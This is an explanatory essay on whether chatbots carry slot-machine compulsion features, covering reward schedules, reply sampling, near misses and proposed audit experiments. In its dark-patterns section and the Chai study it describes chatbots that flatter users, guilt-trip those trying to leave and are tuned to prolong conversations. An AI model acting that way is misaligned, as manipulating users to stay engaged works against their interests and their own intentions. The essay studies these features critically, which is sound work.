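# Gambling-style compulsion features in conversational AI products

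## What makes a slot machine compulsive, and how to compare a chatbot with it

Gambling-style compulsion features are built-in properties of a product that resemble those of a slot machine and may keep people using it longer than they intend. Psychologists began to catalogue such properties in gambling in the 1990s and later looked for them in video games. Chatbots are a newer case. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical system that produces text by predicting likely next words. Chatbots don't take coins or pay jackpots, so an auditor has to compare them with slot machines one feature at a time, starting from what a slot machine does.

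### How a slot machine works

A modern slot machine is a computer in a cabinet. The player inserts banknotes, a bar-coded ticket or a card, the machine converts the money into credits, and a meter on the screen shows how many remain. The player then chooses a stake and presses a button. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* describes what usually happens next. The software requests random numbers, turns them into usable values, matches those values to game elements such as reel symbols, evaluates the combination, and displays the outcome. The numbers come from a random number generator, a device or program whose output has the characteristics of randomness. The spinning reels only display a result that the software has already determined.

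Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play* (2009), used a freedom-of-information law to get the manufacturer's design documents for four games in Ontario, Canada, and then played the games for about 60 hours. A random number generator determines every spin on these machines, so a long losing run does not make a win more likely. (British machines of the period, by contrast, had a built-in compensator that adjusted results towards a target payout.) Over many spins, a machine returns a set share of all stakes, called the payback percentage, and Ontario approved versions of the same game with different percentages. On the 85% version of one game, a player who bets a dollar a spin loses 15 cents a spin on average, so ten dollars last about 67 spins. On the 96.2% version, which looks identical, the average loss is 3.8 cents a spin and ten dollars last about 263 spins.

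The video games allowed a new spin about every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, twice the pace of the games with mechanical reels. Players could halve that time by stopping the reels early. At the maximum stake of $3.75 on a version with a 92.5% payback, the average loss is 28 cents a spin, or about $340 for an hour of unbroken play at the three-second pace.

### What the players are after

Anyone who plays a slot machine for long enough will lose, and regular players know it. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did fieldwork in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, including one stay of eighteen months, and interviewed both heavy players and the people who build and market the machines. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) opens with Mollie, a hotel reservationist who spent whole pay cheques in two-day video poker binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. "I'm not playing to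 win," Mollie told her. She played to stay in what she called the machine zone, a state of absorption in which she was aware only of the screen. Sharon, a card dealer who had trained as a doctor, valued the certainty that she could put in a coin, press the buttons and continue. Schüll told MIT News in *Understanding gambling addiction* that one player resented winning because she had to wait while the jackpot counted up.

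The industry called what these players wanted "time-on-device", and game developers discussed at trade shows how new products could help players get into the zone.

Schüll met most of the gamblers she interviewed at Gamblers Anonymous meetings or at a clinic for problem gamblers, and she did not try to sample randomly. Her fieldwork is good evidence of what compulsive play is like for people caught in it, but not of how many players seek the zone, or how often the machine rather than the player's circumstances brought them there. It is still enough to show that an auditor who clears a chatbot because it pays out no money has overlooked the reward that Mollie described.

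### Reinforcement, habit, compulsion, addiction

In psychology, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes a person or an animal more likely to repeat an action. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more. Relief from boredom or worry can also be a reinforcer, and for players like Mollie the reinforcer seems to be the zone itself. Rewards that come only some of the time can be especially effective at keeping people going. Griffiths and Nuyens (2017), in *An Overview of Structural Characteristics in Problematic Video Game Playing*, call this the partial reinforcement effect and count it among the most important mechanisms in both slot machines and video games.

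Reinforcement is also ordinary. A useful answer reinforces asking, which nobody should object to. An audit therefore needs terms for what the reinforcement leads to, but product teams, journalists and clinicians tend to confuse four of them.

Engagement is the amount of use, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, such as opening a chatbot when sitting down at a desk, and it may serve the person well. Compulsive use continues against the person's own intention or despite harm to them. A translator who spends nine hours a day with a chatbot because the job requires it is a heavy user, but the hours alone do not make the use compulsive. Someone who means to stop at midnight but is still typing at two, night after night, may be a compulsive user on far fewer hours.

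Addiction, in the clinical sense, is a diagnosis given to a person. The American Psychiatric Association first recognised pathological gambling in 1980. Its current manual, the DSM-5, uses the term gambling disorder, groups it with substance addictions, and requires at least four of nine signs within a year, including failed attempts to stop and lies about the extent of the gambling. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 also classes gambling disorder as an addictive behaviour, and its criteria include impaired control and gambling that continues despite harm. Inspecting a product's features therefore cannot establish that anyone has the disorder, and whether heavy chatbot use can ever amount to an addiction is a question for studies of users.

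### Why study the product as well as the player

Schüll cites estimates that 1 to 2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any given time, and that another 3 to 4% have a less severe problem. The gambling industry has used these small numbers to argue that the problem lies in the players and not the products. A 2010 white paper from the American Gaming Association placed it "within the individuals". An Australian federal commission concluded in the same year that the technology of the games, their accessibility and the conduct of venues mattered as much as the traits of the players. Schüll also reports research, beginning in 2002, in which regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This held even for people who had gambled in other ways without trouble, so the difference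 is harder to explain by the kind of person who chooses machines.

Researchers call the built-in properties of a game, such as its speed or its pattern of rewards, structural characteristics. Some people are also more vulnerable than others, and Griffiths and Nuyens treat psychological, biological, social, situational and structural factors as parts of one explanation, none of them sufficient alone. Structural characteristics are a practical focus because a company can change its product but not its customers' histories.

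In *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*, Leino, Torsheim and colleagues (2014) studied how these characteristics relate to gambling outside the laboratory. They used the records of all 31,109 people who gambled in January 2010 on a network of Norwegian state-run terminals with eight games. The games' reward features, meaning their payback percentage and the frequency and size of their wins and jackpots, accounted for 27% of the variation in how many bets people made. Adding the players' age and gender raised the figure only to 30%.

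That is a substantial share, but the comparison somewhat overstates the machines' influence. Age and gender were the only personal facts available, so the model left out impulsiveness, debt and depression. There were only eight games, and players chose which to play. The terminals also enforced a ten-minute break after an hour and capped losses, which cut off the heaviest play. The outcome was the number of bets, which measures engagement, not compulsion. Contrary to expectation, games with less frequent wins attracted more bets, which is a reason for caution when inferring a feature's effect from theory alone.

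### From casinos to phones

Video-game researchers borrowed the gambling vocabulary first. Griffiths and Nuyens describe a taxonomy from 2010 that sorts the structural characteristics of video games into 24 kinds, including near misses and intermittent rewards. The evidence is weaker than for gambling, where dozens of experiments have varied one feature at a time and shown that it can prolong play. Many of the video-game studies are small and rely on volunteers' self-reports. They suggest that problem play is mostly associated with rewards that take a long time to earn, such as experience points or full completion of a game. A slot machine with three-second games offers no such rewards, so the features that matter can differ between products.

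App designers drew on a related field, persuasive technology, which is the design of software that changes what people do. The psychologist B. J. Fogg taught it at Stanford University from the late 1990s. In Fogg's model, a person acts when motivation, ease and a prompt coincide. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) gave product teams a loop with four steps: a trigger such as a notification, a simple action, a reward that varies, and an investment, such as a profile or a list of followers, that gives the user a reason to return. Pull-to-refresh and the endless feed both fit this loop well. With pull-to-refresh, the user drags the screen down and something new may or may not appear. An endless feed loads more items as the user scrolls, so the user never reaches the bottom of the page and has no natural place to stop.

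In 2019 the Center for Humane Technology introduced its interview *What Happened in Vegas with Natasha Dow Schüll* by describing the casino's designs as having reappeared on virtually every smartphone screen. The likeness is real, but it is much better evidence of where designers may have found their ideas than of whether a particular app makes anyone use it against their own wishes.

### Chatbots and the 37 dark patterns

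Two kinds of chatbot need separate treatment. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are offered for any task. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold or used mainly as a friend, partner or character. People also use general-purpose chatbots for company, so an auditor should find out how people use a product before relying on its label.

The broadest list of suspect features for both kinds is in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that work against the user's interest. Joshi and colleagues collected them from earlier research on websites, games and other technologies, and kept those relevant to chatbots. They then analysed how each might appear in a conversation, looked for initial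 examples in existing products, and sorted the patterns into five groups.

| Group | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Saving all chats by default; false promises of secrecy |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Posing as a therapist; a faint exit button beside a bold "keep chatting" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Auto-play; infinite scroll; variable rewards; gamification |
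| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Sycophancy; guilt when the user tries to leave |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Blurred pictures that only a paid plan reveals |

There are 37 patterns in total, but the summary table has 33 rows because four rows each combine two patterns. The patterns most similar to gambling features are in the engagement group. An audit of only that group would miss a good deal. For example, a chatbot that pleads with a departing user also prolongs the session, but that pattern is in the emotional connection group.

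The taxonomy lists possible patterns, with illustrations from press reports, other published cases and trial prompts that Joshi and colleagues ran themselves. They warn that the trials are only indicative and that the same prompt may bring a different reply next time. They had no examples of some patterns. They knew of no company that targets users at vulnerable moments, for instance, and of no chatbot that makes people pay to avoid losing what they already have. Their recommendations mention the "prevalence" of several patterns, but they did not sample products or conversations in a way that could measure it. An auditor can cite the taxonomy as a reason to look for a feature, but not as evidence that a given chatbot has it.

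### Four questions for each feature

Four questions are enough to assess a candidate feature. One example is Replika's streak, which rewards users who log in every day for a week. They can spend such rewards on clothes or furniture for the character.

*Is the same structure present?* An auditor can answer this by observation, provided they first define the gambling feature precisely enough that a chatbot could fail to match it. Harrigan and Dixon timed spins with a watch and read the design documents. For the streak, the auditor would note what earns the reward and whether the user can predict it. A reward for seven days in a row is predictable, so the streak looks more like a casino loyalty card than a spin. Casinos use the cards Schüll describes to record how much people play and reward them with free meals and rooms.

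A chatbot feature can resemble a slot machine feature but work through a different psychological mechanism. People may keep up a streak of chats with a character because they want the reward, because they hate to break a run, or because they would have talked to the character anyway. Telling these reasons apart takes an experiment, or at least a comparison of users with and without the feature.

*Is there evidence that the feature makes people use the product more than they intend?* The auditor needs a record of what users meant to do, such as a limit they set or a plan they stated beforehand, to compare with what they did, because a rise in daily log-ins shows only engagement. Ideally, the feature would be on for some users, chosen at random, and off for others.

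A compulsive feature in a chatbot may be designed or may emerge from training. Replika chose to build a streak, but it is harder to trace why a chatbot writes a sentence that tempts the user to ask one more question. Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's output depends on its training data, the goals of its fine-tuning, its standing instructions and the user's prompts, as well as on the interface. Designing a compulsive feature doesn't necessarily imply a wish to harm. Schüll told MIT News that none of the game designers she studied asked how to addict people; they talked about profit. The distinction between designed and learned features matters most when fixing them. A company can quickly delete a streak from the code, while a tendency learned in training may require new instructions or further training, followed by another test to check that it has gone.

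## Testing for unpredictable rewards

A slot machine pays out on some spins, and the player cannot predict which. An auditor can check a chatbot for the variable rewards on Joshi and colleagues' list by using a definition that psychologists developed decades ago in experiments with rats and pigeons.

### Skinner's schedules

In the early 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner was running out of food pellets and began to wonder why he had to reward every lever press his rats made. He tried rewarding only the first press after each minute had passed, and to his surprise the rats pressed more. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster later spent years studying such rules, which they called schedules of reinforcement, mostly with pigeons that pecked a key for grain.

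*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) distinguishes reward schedules based on the number of actions from those based on time. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, like the free coffee after ten stamps on a café card. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of actions needed varies unpredictably, so any action may bring the reward. On one such schedule in the book, a pigeon needed about 360 pecks on average to get grain, but it could take anywhere from 1 to 720. On an interval schedule, the first action after a certain time brings the reward and earlier actions have no effect, as when someone checks a letterbox before the post has come.

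To find out why pigeons peck so fast on variable-ratio schedules, Ferster and Skinner linked two boxes so that whenever the bird in one earned grain, the next peck in the other would earn grain too. Both birds had the same chances to eat, but only the first could bring the grain sooner by pecking faster. The first bird sped up, while the second kept roughly its old rate. Pressing a button for another chatbot reply is like the first bird's situation, because more presses bring more replies, while opening an app to see whether a character has written is more like the second's.

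The experimenters kept the pigeons hungry by holding them below their normal weight, but the birds still stopped pecking if the average number of pecks required for grain was too high. A bird that had always received grain for every peck would give up if the experimenters moved it straight to a demanding schedule, so they had to raise the number gradually.

### Why occasional rewards are hard to give up

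When rewards stop, an animal or a person eventually stops trying, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction usually takes longer after occasional rewards than after constant ones. One explanation, described in the paper *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that someone who expects only occasional rewards needs many failures to learn that the rewards have ended. Occasional reward is also the norm in natural environments, according to the paper, so finding it in a product does not prove that the product has a compulsion feature.

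If each action has a 0.2 probability of being rewarded, whatever happened before, the average wait for a reward is five actions (1 ÷ 0.2). The chance that ten actions in a row all go unrewarded is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so ten failures are only weak evidence that the rewards have stopped. If the probability is 0.95 instead, the chance of two failures in a row is only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so a user who sees two has good reason to think that something has changed.

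The last column of the table shows how many failures in a row would make it more likely than not that the rewards have ended for good, assuming a person starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of this.

| Chance that an action pays off | Average wait, in actions | Chance of two failures in a row | Failures needed to conclude that rewards have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11.1 | 83% | 49 |
| 20% | 5 | 64% | 21 |
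| 30% | 3.3 | 49% | 13 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 9% | 4 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 0.25% | 2 |

The 9% in the top row is the win rate of a three-reel mechanical slot machine, as given in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016). They tested the 30% and 70% rates on 122 people from the University of Nottingham, using a simulated slot machine. On each turn, a player could stake 3p or skip. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying out without notice, and 50 more turns followed.

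While the wins lasted, the 70% group gambled on about 90% of turns, compared with about 80% for the 30% group. After the wins stopped, the 30% group kept gambling for longer. Using a statistical model, James and colleagues estimate that with ten seconds between turns, an average player made about 26 more gambles after the 30% rate and about 6 after the 70% rate. With three seconds between turns, the estimates are about 19 and 8.

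Unlike a casino game, this one paid out more than players staked. A win averaged 20p, so even the 30% version returned about twice the stake. James and colleagues excluded three players who quit as soon as they had their £10, all from the 30% group with the longer gap. Excluding them probably made the difference look a little larger, but the main finding agrees with many earlier experiments.

In the experiment, frequent rewards also led to more play while they lasted, and the effect of occasional rewards appeared only after the rewards stopped. This suggests that users of a less predictable chatbot will persist for longer through replies that give them nothing, but an auditor should not assume that the chatbot will get more use overall.

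### How a chatbot's replies come to vary

A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, where each piece is a word or part of a word. At each step, it scores every possible next piece. The program then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next piece at random, which is called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The program divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and scales the answers to add up to 100%. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top word's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the word with the highest score.

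Small differences grow because each word the program picks becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Even if the most likely word had a 99% chance at every step, the program would pick it every time in only about 13% of 200-word replies. The same question can therefore get a different reply each time.

Engineers use sampling because text made only of the likeliest words tends to be flat and repetitive, and because someone who asks for another version of a paragraph wants it to differ from the last one. They were doing so long before there were chatbot users to retain.

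An audit has to distinguish variation in wording from variation in reward. Twenty replies to a question about the capital of Australia may all be worded differently, but if they all answer "Canberra", they are equally satisfying. The reward schedule becomes unpredictable only when some replies give users what they came for and others do not.

The regenerate button is the clearest place to look for unpredictable rewards. It replaces a reply with another to the same prompt, so each press is a new draw that takes a few seconds. Some role-play apps let users swipe through alternative replies from a character, which makes the draws faster and encourages users to compare them. Image generation is similar because the same description can produce a picture that is just right or one that puts the red coat on the wrong person. A companion chatbot's warmth can also vary. If a character answers the same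 greeting tenderly one evening and curtly the next, affection may be an unpredictable reward for saying hello.

### The dopamine argument

Shen and Yoon (2025), in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, identified four features that might encourage addictive use: replies that differ between attempts, text that appears immediately and unfolds on the screen, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies. Uncertain rewards tend to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from rewards. Shen and Yoon argued that a chatbot's varying replies may therefore have an effect like that of a slot machine.

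The argument is based on neuroscience research into other activities, not on measurements of dopamine in people using chatbots. It also relies on the assumption that varied replies make the reward uncertain, but the Canberra example shows that replies can vary while the reward stays predictable. The argument is a good reason to run a test, but an auditor can't cite it as a test result.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) later analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They coded the design elements that people blamed, drawing on the 2025 analysis and adding new elements as they found them. The final list of nine includes agreeableness and instant feedback but not unpredictability. Even in the entries about role-play, where one might expect unpredictability to come up, people mentioned customisation (22 entries)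 and the limitless choice of topics and characters (17).

Shen and colleagues conclude from the entries that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which is almost the opposite of a slot machine. One user did say of AI search tools, in the researchers' paraphrase, that "the variety of new responses you can get is unmatched". But this is an attraction to novelty, and a person can enjoy not knowing what a reply will contain without doubting that it will be good. The Reddit study still doesn't rule out unpredictability, because people don't always know what keeps them doing something. A slot machine player might well blame the lights or the jackpot before the payout schedule.

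### Measuring how often a reply satisfies

An auditor can begin without the company's data by choosing a few dozen prompts for each main use of the product, such as factual questions, drafting, role-play and pictures, preferably based on what real users ask. The auditor then sends each prompt 20 times at the product's normal settings, in a new chat each time, and notes the date and model version. Role-play prompts also need some earlier conversation, copied identically into every chat, because a character's reply depends on the story so far.

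Next, people who use the product for that purpose read the replies in random order and say whether they would have stopped there or asked for another. The share of replies at which they would have stopped estimates the probability that an action is rewarded, and the auditor can compare it with the table above. For warmth, the raters score how affectionate each reply to the same greeting is, and the auditor checks how much the scores vary.

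Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of the share that are satisfying. If 17 of them are, the estimate is 85%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. With 170 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 79% to 89%, provided the replies come from prompts of similar difficulty.

An average satisfaction rate can also hide whether rewards are unpredictable. Suppose half of all replies satisfy users. If every prompt succeeds half the time, each request is a coin toss. But if the chatbot always writes good emails and bad sonnets, users soon learn to ask for emails, and the reward becomes predictable. The report should therefore give the share of satisfying replies for each prompt. It is also useful to ask users, before they see a reply, whether they expect it to satisfy them. If they are nearly always right, they can predict the reward.

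The auditor should repeat the test on both new and long-standing accounts. Ferster and Skinner had to start their pigeons on easy schedules before moving them to hard ones. A chatbot that satisfies new users most of the time and long-standing ones less often would follow the same pattern, whether or not the company planned it.

### What users do after a disappointing reply

With access to usage records, the auditor can check how often people regenerate a reply after getting a good one. Someone who wanted an email will stop there, but someone who enjoys the gamble itself may keep regenerating, as a slot machine player keeps playing after a win. The auditor can also check whether people regenerate more often after replies they disliked, but a rise would be weak evidence by itself, because anyone who needs a usable email will ask again when the first draft is bad.

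An auditor can also test whether users return sooner after bad sessions than after good ones. This would be surprising, because poor service normally drives people away. However, these users might only have an unfinished task, so the auditor should check whether they resume the old request. People with difficult tasks are also likely to have both more failures and more visits, so it is safer to compare each user's own return times after good and bad sessions than to compare different users.

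A slot machine player can't change the odds of the next spin, but a chatbot user may well get a better reply by writing a clearer prompt. The auditor can test this by comparing the success rates of reworded prompts and plain regeneration. If rewording helps, the user is solving a problem. If it doesn't help but users are convinced it does, the product may be encouraging what gambling researchers call the illusion of control, an overestimate of how much one's actions affect the outcome. James and colleagues describe it as common among problem gamblers.

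### How far the parallel holds

Most replies from a current general-purpose chatbot to everyday questions probably satisfy the person who asked. The chatbot therefore belongs near the bottom row of the table, where rewards are close to constant. Its users may rely on it heavily, but they should notice quickly when it gets worse and have little reason to keep trying. Unlike a losing spin, a reply is also useful in itself.

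The case is stronger for role-play and pictures. A request for a particular scene or face can go slightly wrong in many ways, and only the user can judge whether the result is what they imagined. The share of satisfying results is therefore likely to be lower, especially for users with exact tastes. James and colleagues found the greatest persistence when occasional wins were combined with a longer wait between turns, so the wait for a picture is not necessarily a safeguard.

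*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports that users of Chai, an app for talking to chatbot characters, mostly rated messages highly and gave very few one-star ratings. That suggests fairly steady satisfaction, even on a role-play app. But users who rate messages are not a random sample, and someone can rate a reply above one star and still want another reply.

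Sampling has an innocent origin, which counts against deliberate manipulation, but a person who swipes through forty replies has the same experience whatever the engineers intended. Intent is clearer with coins, streaks and paid random rewards, because the company chooses the rules directly. Some American bills also mention unpredictable rewards, so auditors should specify exactly which reward they mean and how often users receive it.

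### An experiment on unpredictability

To show that unpredictability itself prolongs use, an experiment has to vary how unpredictable the replies are while keeping their average quality the same. Otherwise, people might use one version more only because its replies are better. Researchers do not seem to have published such an experiment on a chatbot, although a company could have run one privately.

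The Chai paper comes closest in method. For thirty days, the company assigned new users to one of four groups. One group had the ordinary chatbot. For each of the other three, Chai influenced the chatbot's replies with a different reward model, a program that predicts how users will react to a reply. These predicted whether the conversation would continue, whether the user would not ask for a retry, or both together. The researchers then measured the length of conversations, how often people retried, and how many users remained on set days up to the thirtieth. Using a reward model slowed the loss of users, and the model that predicted continued conversation lengthened chats much more than the one that predicted no retry. The experiment changed which replies people received but did not vary how predictable their quality was, so its results cannot show the effect of unpredictable rewards. They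 do show that a company can run a randomised test with the right measurements.

To test the effect of unpredictable rewards, researchers might generate several candidate replies to each message and have a model score them. One group of users would always receive a reply with a middling score, while the other would randomly receive the best or the worst, in proportions that gave both groups the same average score. Users would say at the start of each session how long they meant to stay, and the researchers would count regenerations, return visits and minutes beyond the planned stopping time. Participants would have to consent to the possibility of poor replies, and the test should exclude conversations about health or distress, where one bad reply could do harm.

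The counts need careful analysis because most people will press regenerate a few times or never, and a handful will press it hundreds of times. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) criticises gambling experiments for applying ordinary averages to such lopsided counts. In one much-cited study, the group that persisted most made about 10 further plays on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of more than 11. Since nobody can play fewer than zero times, a few very persistent people had probably pulled the average up. Researchers testing a conversational AI product should publish the whole distribution for each group and look separately at the people at the high end, who are most likely to be using the product compulsively.

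## Testing for near misses and losses presented as wins

Most spins on a slot machine lose, but the machine can make a loss feel like a win or close to one. A near miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. A loss disguised as a win returns less than the stake, but the machine celebrates it like a win. An auditor can look for both in a chatbot, but near misses are harder to judge there because a program that almost works, unlike two worthless cherries, may be nearly finished.

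### How virtual reels produce near misses

On a mechanical reel with 22 stops, each stop comes up equally often. If one stop carries the jackpot symbol, the symbol lands on the payline (the line that determines wins) once in 22 spins on average. It lands just above or below the line twice in 22 spins, so this reel produces two near misses for every hit.

Virtual reels let slot machines show near misses more often than physical reels alone would. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, explains that since 1983 North American machines have used a software list of stops, called a virtual reel, that is longer than the physical reel. The machine picks an entry at random and turns the physical reel to the matching stop. One published design has 72 entries, with one for the jackpot symbol and five for each of the blank stops beside it. On average, the symbol therefore lands on the payline once in 72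 spins and right beside it ten times, though a near miss does not affect the next spin.

Manufacturers also had reason to want virtual reels because they allow rarer, and so larger, jackpots. Three physical reels with 22 stops each allow only 10,648 combinations, while three virtual reels with 72 entries each allow 373,248. But Harrigan points out that a designer could have the long odds without the extra near misses by giving each paying symbol a single blank entry on either side.

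### What Nevada decided

At Nevada's 1983 hearing on virtual reels, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT objected that jackpot symbols might appear beside the payline far more often than on it, which he called "false advertising". He also said that if the state allowed this, IGT would certainly want to do it too. The state approved virtual reels, and by 1989, according to a gaming commissioner, nearly every machine in Nevada's casinos had near misses in some form.

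The ruling from that period concerned Universal, a Japanese-owned company. Its software first determined whether a spin had lost, then chose a display for each loss from a table. These displays often had jackpot symbols on the payline. The Los Angeles Times, in *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* (1989), reported that the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against the feature and gave Universal until the end of the year to alter its machines, which made up nearly a tenth of the 122,000 in the state. The commission still allowed near misses above and below the payline. Universal's lawyer thought this distinction was absurd because both kinds were near misses.

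Nevada then banned any variable second decision that affects the result a player sees. Its regulations, as they stood in 2006, did not mention clustered blanks. Ontario's 2007 draft standard for single-line games instead let jackpot symbols appear next to the payline up to 12 times, on average, for each time they appeared on it, so the 72-entry reel would have passed. Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly indicate a near miss. An auditor can use both North American methods by asking how the software chooses what to display and counting how often each display appears.

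### Whether near misses prolong play

In an often-cited 2001 experiment, Kassinove and Schare had people play 50 rounds on a simulated machine with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. They then removed all wins and near misses and let people play on for as long as they liked. In this second phase, the 30% group played about 10 rounds on average, while the other two groups played 6 and 7. Pisklak and colleagues criticise the averages and find it puzzling that near misses should sustain play in a phase that had none.

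In a 2003 experiment by Côté and colleagues, wins stopped for everyone after 48 rounds, but one group continued to see near misses and played for longer. However, each of the nine wins in the first phase had followed a near miss, and there were only twelve near misses, so players had seen 75% of near misses followed by a win. Near misses on a real machine don't predict wins, so this group had a good reason to keep playing, which casino players don't have.

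Brain imaging seemed to explain the effect of near misses. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) used a two-reel game that paid 50p on a sixth of spins and stopped one place before or after a win on a third. Forty volunteers rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses, but near misses made them want to continue more if they had chosen the symbol themselves. In 15 other volunteers, near misses raised activity in the ventral striatum and anterior insula, which also responded to wins. The study measured the desire to keep playing but did not measure how long anyone would have continued.

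Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near misses. Nine found that near misses increased the motivation to play or persist. Eight looked at how people gambled over a session, with mixed results. Three of these found longer play, and three found no effect on the number of gambles. Two of the three that found longer play are the 2001 and 2003 experiments. The review's counts are also a little unreliable. Barton and colleagues state in their discussion that near misses raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 10 of 11 studies, but their results section includes only ten studies that measured it and cites seven as finding the increase.

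Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. In two experiments with eight pigeons each, the birds pecked somewhat more after near misses in one and somewhat less in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also recruited 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of 40 cents. After 300 plays, without notice, near misses replaced the wins for some students, and losses that looked less like wins replaced them for others. Among the 178 students who played that long, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* quotes Pisklak as asking others to test problem gamblers.

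The dispute has continued. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, mention the objection that the 2019 game was too unlike a slot machine because it lit up coloured circles instead of spinning reels. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, used a simulated three-reel machine and registered their predictions in advance. Near misses made people more eager to continue (169 participants), quicker to start the next spin (170) and more willing to raise their bets (172). People also found them more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of the 2009 result. In a replication with scratch cards, near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought, according to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*,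 an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Near misses probably affect how strongly gamblers want to keep playing, how fast they play and how much they bet over the next few seconds. The evidence that near misses lengthen whole sessions is weak, even for slot machines. An auditor who finds something like a near miss in a chatbot has reason to measure its effects but cannot assume them.

### Losses disguised as wins

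Suppose a slot machine player bets 20 credits, one on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 8 credits. The machine plays music, flashes its lights and counts up the 8 credits, although the player has lost 12 credits on the spin.

Betting on more lines makes losses presented as wins more common. King-Parker and Sharman describe a simulation of a real game in which a one-line bet paid something on 15.4% of spins and a 20-line bet on 47.9%. Both returned 90.5% of the money staked. The 20-line player "won" about three times as often but lost about 20 times as much, because the stake was 20 times as large.

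Slot machine players tend to overestimate how often they win, more so when the sound is on. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set contained 28 real wins and 28 losses presented as wins. When asked how often they had won more than they bet, players guessed 36 times on average with the sound on and 33 with it off. Most also preferred the game with sound.

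*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) tested whether a sound could help players recognise losses disguised as wins. The 73 students had 27 real wins in 200 spins. Those who began with the ordinary game guessed that they had won about 50 times, and their guesses fell to about 38 when they moved on to a version that played an unpleasant sound after every loss, disguised or not. Students who began with the unpleasant sound guessed about 46, which was not significantly different from 50, and then about 44 for the ordinary game. The sound seems to have helped mainly students who had already played the ordinary game and could compare the two.

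The evidence that disguised losses inflate people's sense of winning is more consistent than the evidence on near misses. There is less evidence on whether disguised losses prolong play. Scarfe and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-risk gamblers played longest with a moderate number of disguised losses and stopped sooner with few or many.

### Almost-right answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script, and the script runs but puts the dates in the wrong column. One more prompt may well fix it. Pisklak and colleagues compare this kind of situation to basketball, where a throw that almost goes in helps the player improve the next one. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling games exploit a way of learning that evolved for such skill-based tasks. To tell whether a chatbot's near misses are like those in basketball or those in gambling, an auditor has to check whether another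 attempt raises the chance of success and whether the user knows by how much.

The auditor needs to test whether a failed attempt improves the odds of the next one. A higher chance of success over many attempts doesn't show this, because ten spins of a slot machine are also more likely to include a win than one. The auditor can choose tasks with a clear pass mark, such as writing code that must pass automated tests, and collect replies that narrowly fail, for example by passing at least 80% of the tests. For each failed reply, a user asks the chatbot to fix the fault and, separately, sends the original request again in a new chat. Before seeing the fix, the user estimates the chance that it will work.

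The results below are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Chatbot | Fix succeeds | Fresh start succeeds | Users' estimate for the fix | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 65% | Real progress, and users judge it well |
| B | 60% | 30% | 90% | Real progress, but users expect too much |
| C | 30% | 30% | 70% | The failed answer was no help, but users think it was |

Only chatbot C behaves like a slot machine. With 100 tasks, the true rate behind a measured 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so detecting differences smaller than these requires more tasks.

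The auditor should repeat the comparison after the fifth and tenth attempts, because a chatbot can be like A on the second attempt and like C on the tenth. In a long session, one repair can break something else, and the chance of success may fall while the user's hopes stay high.

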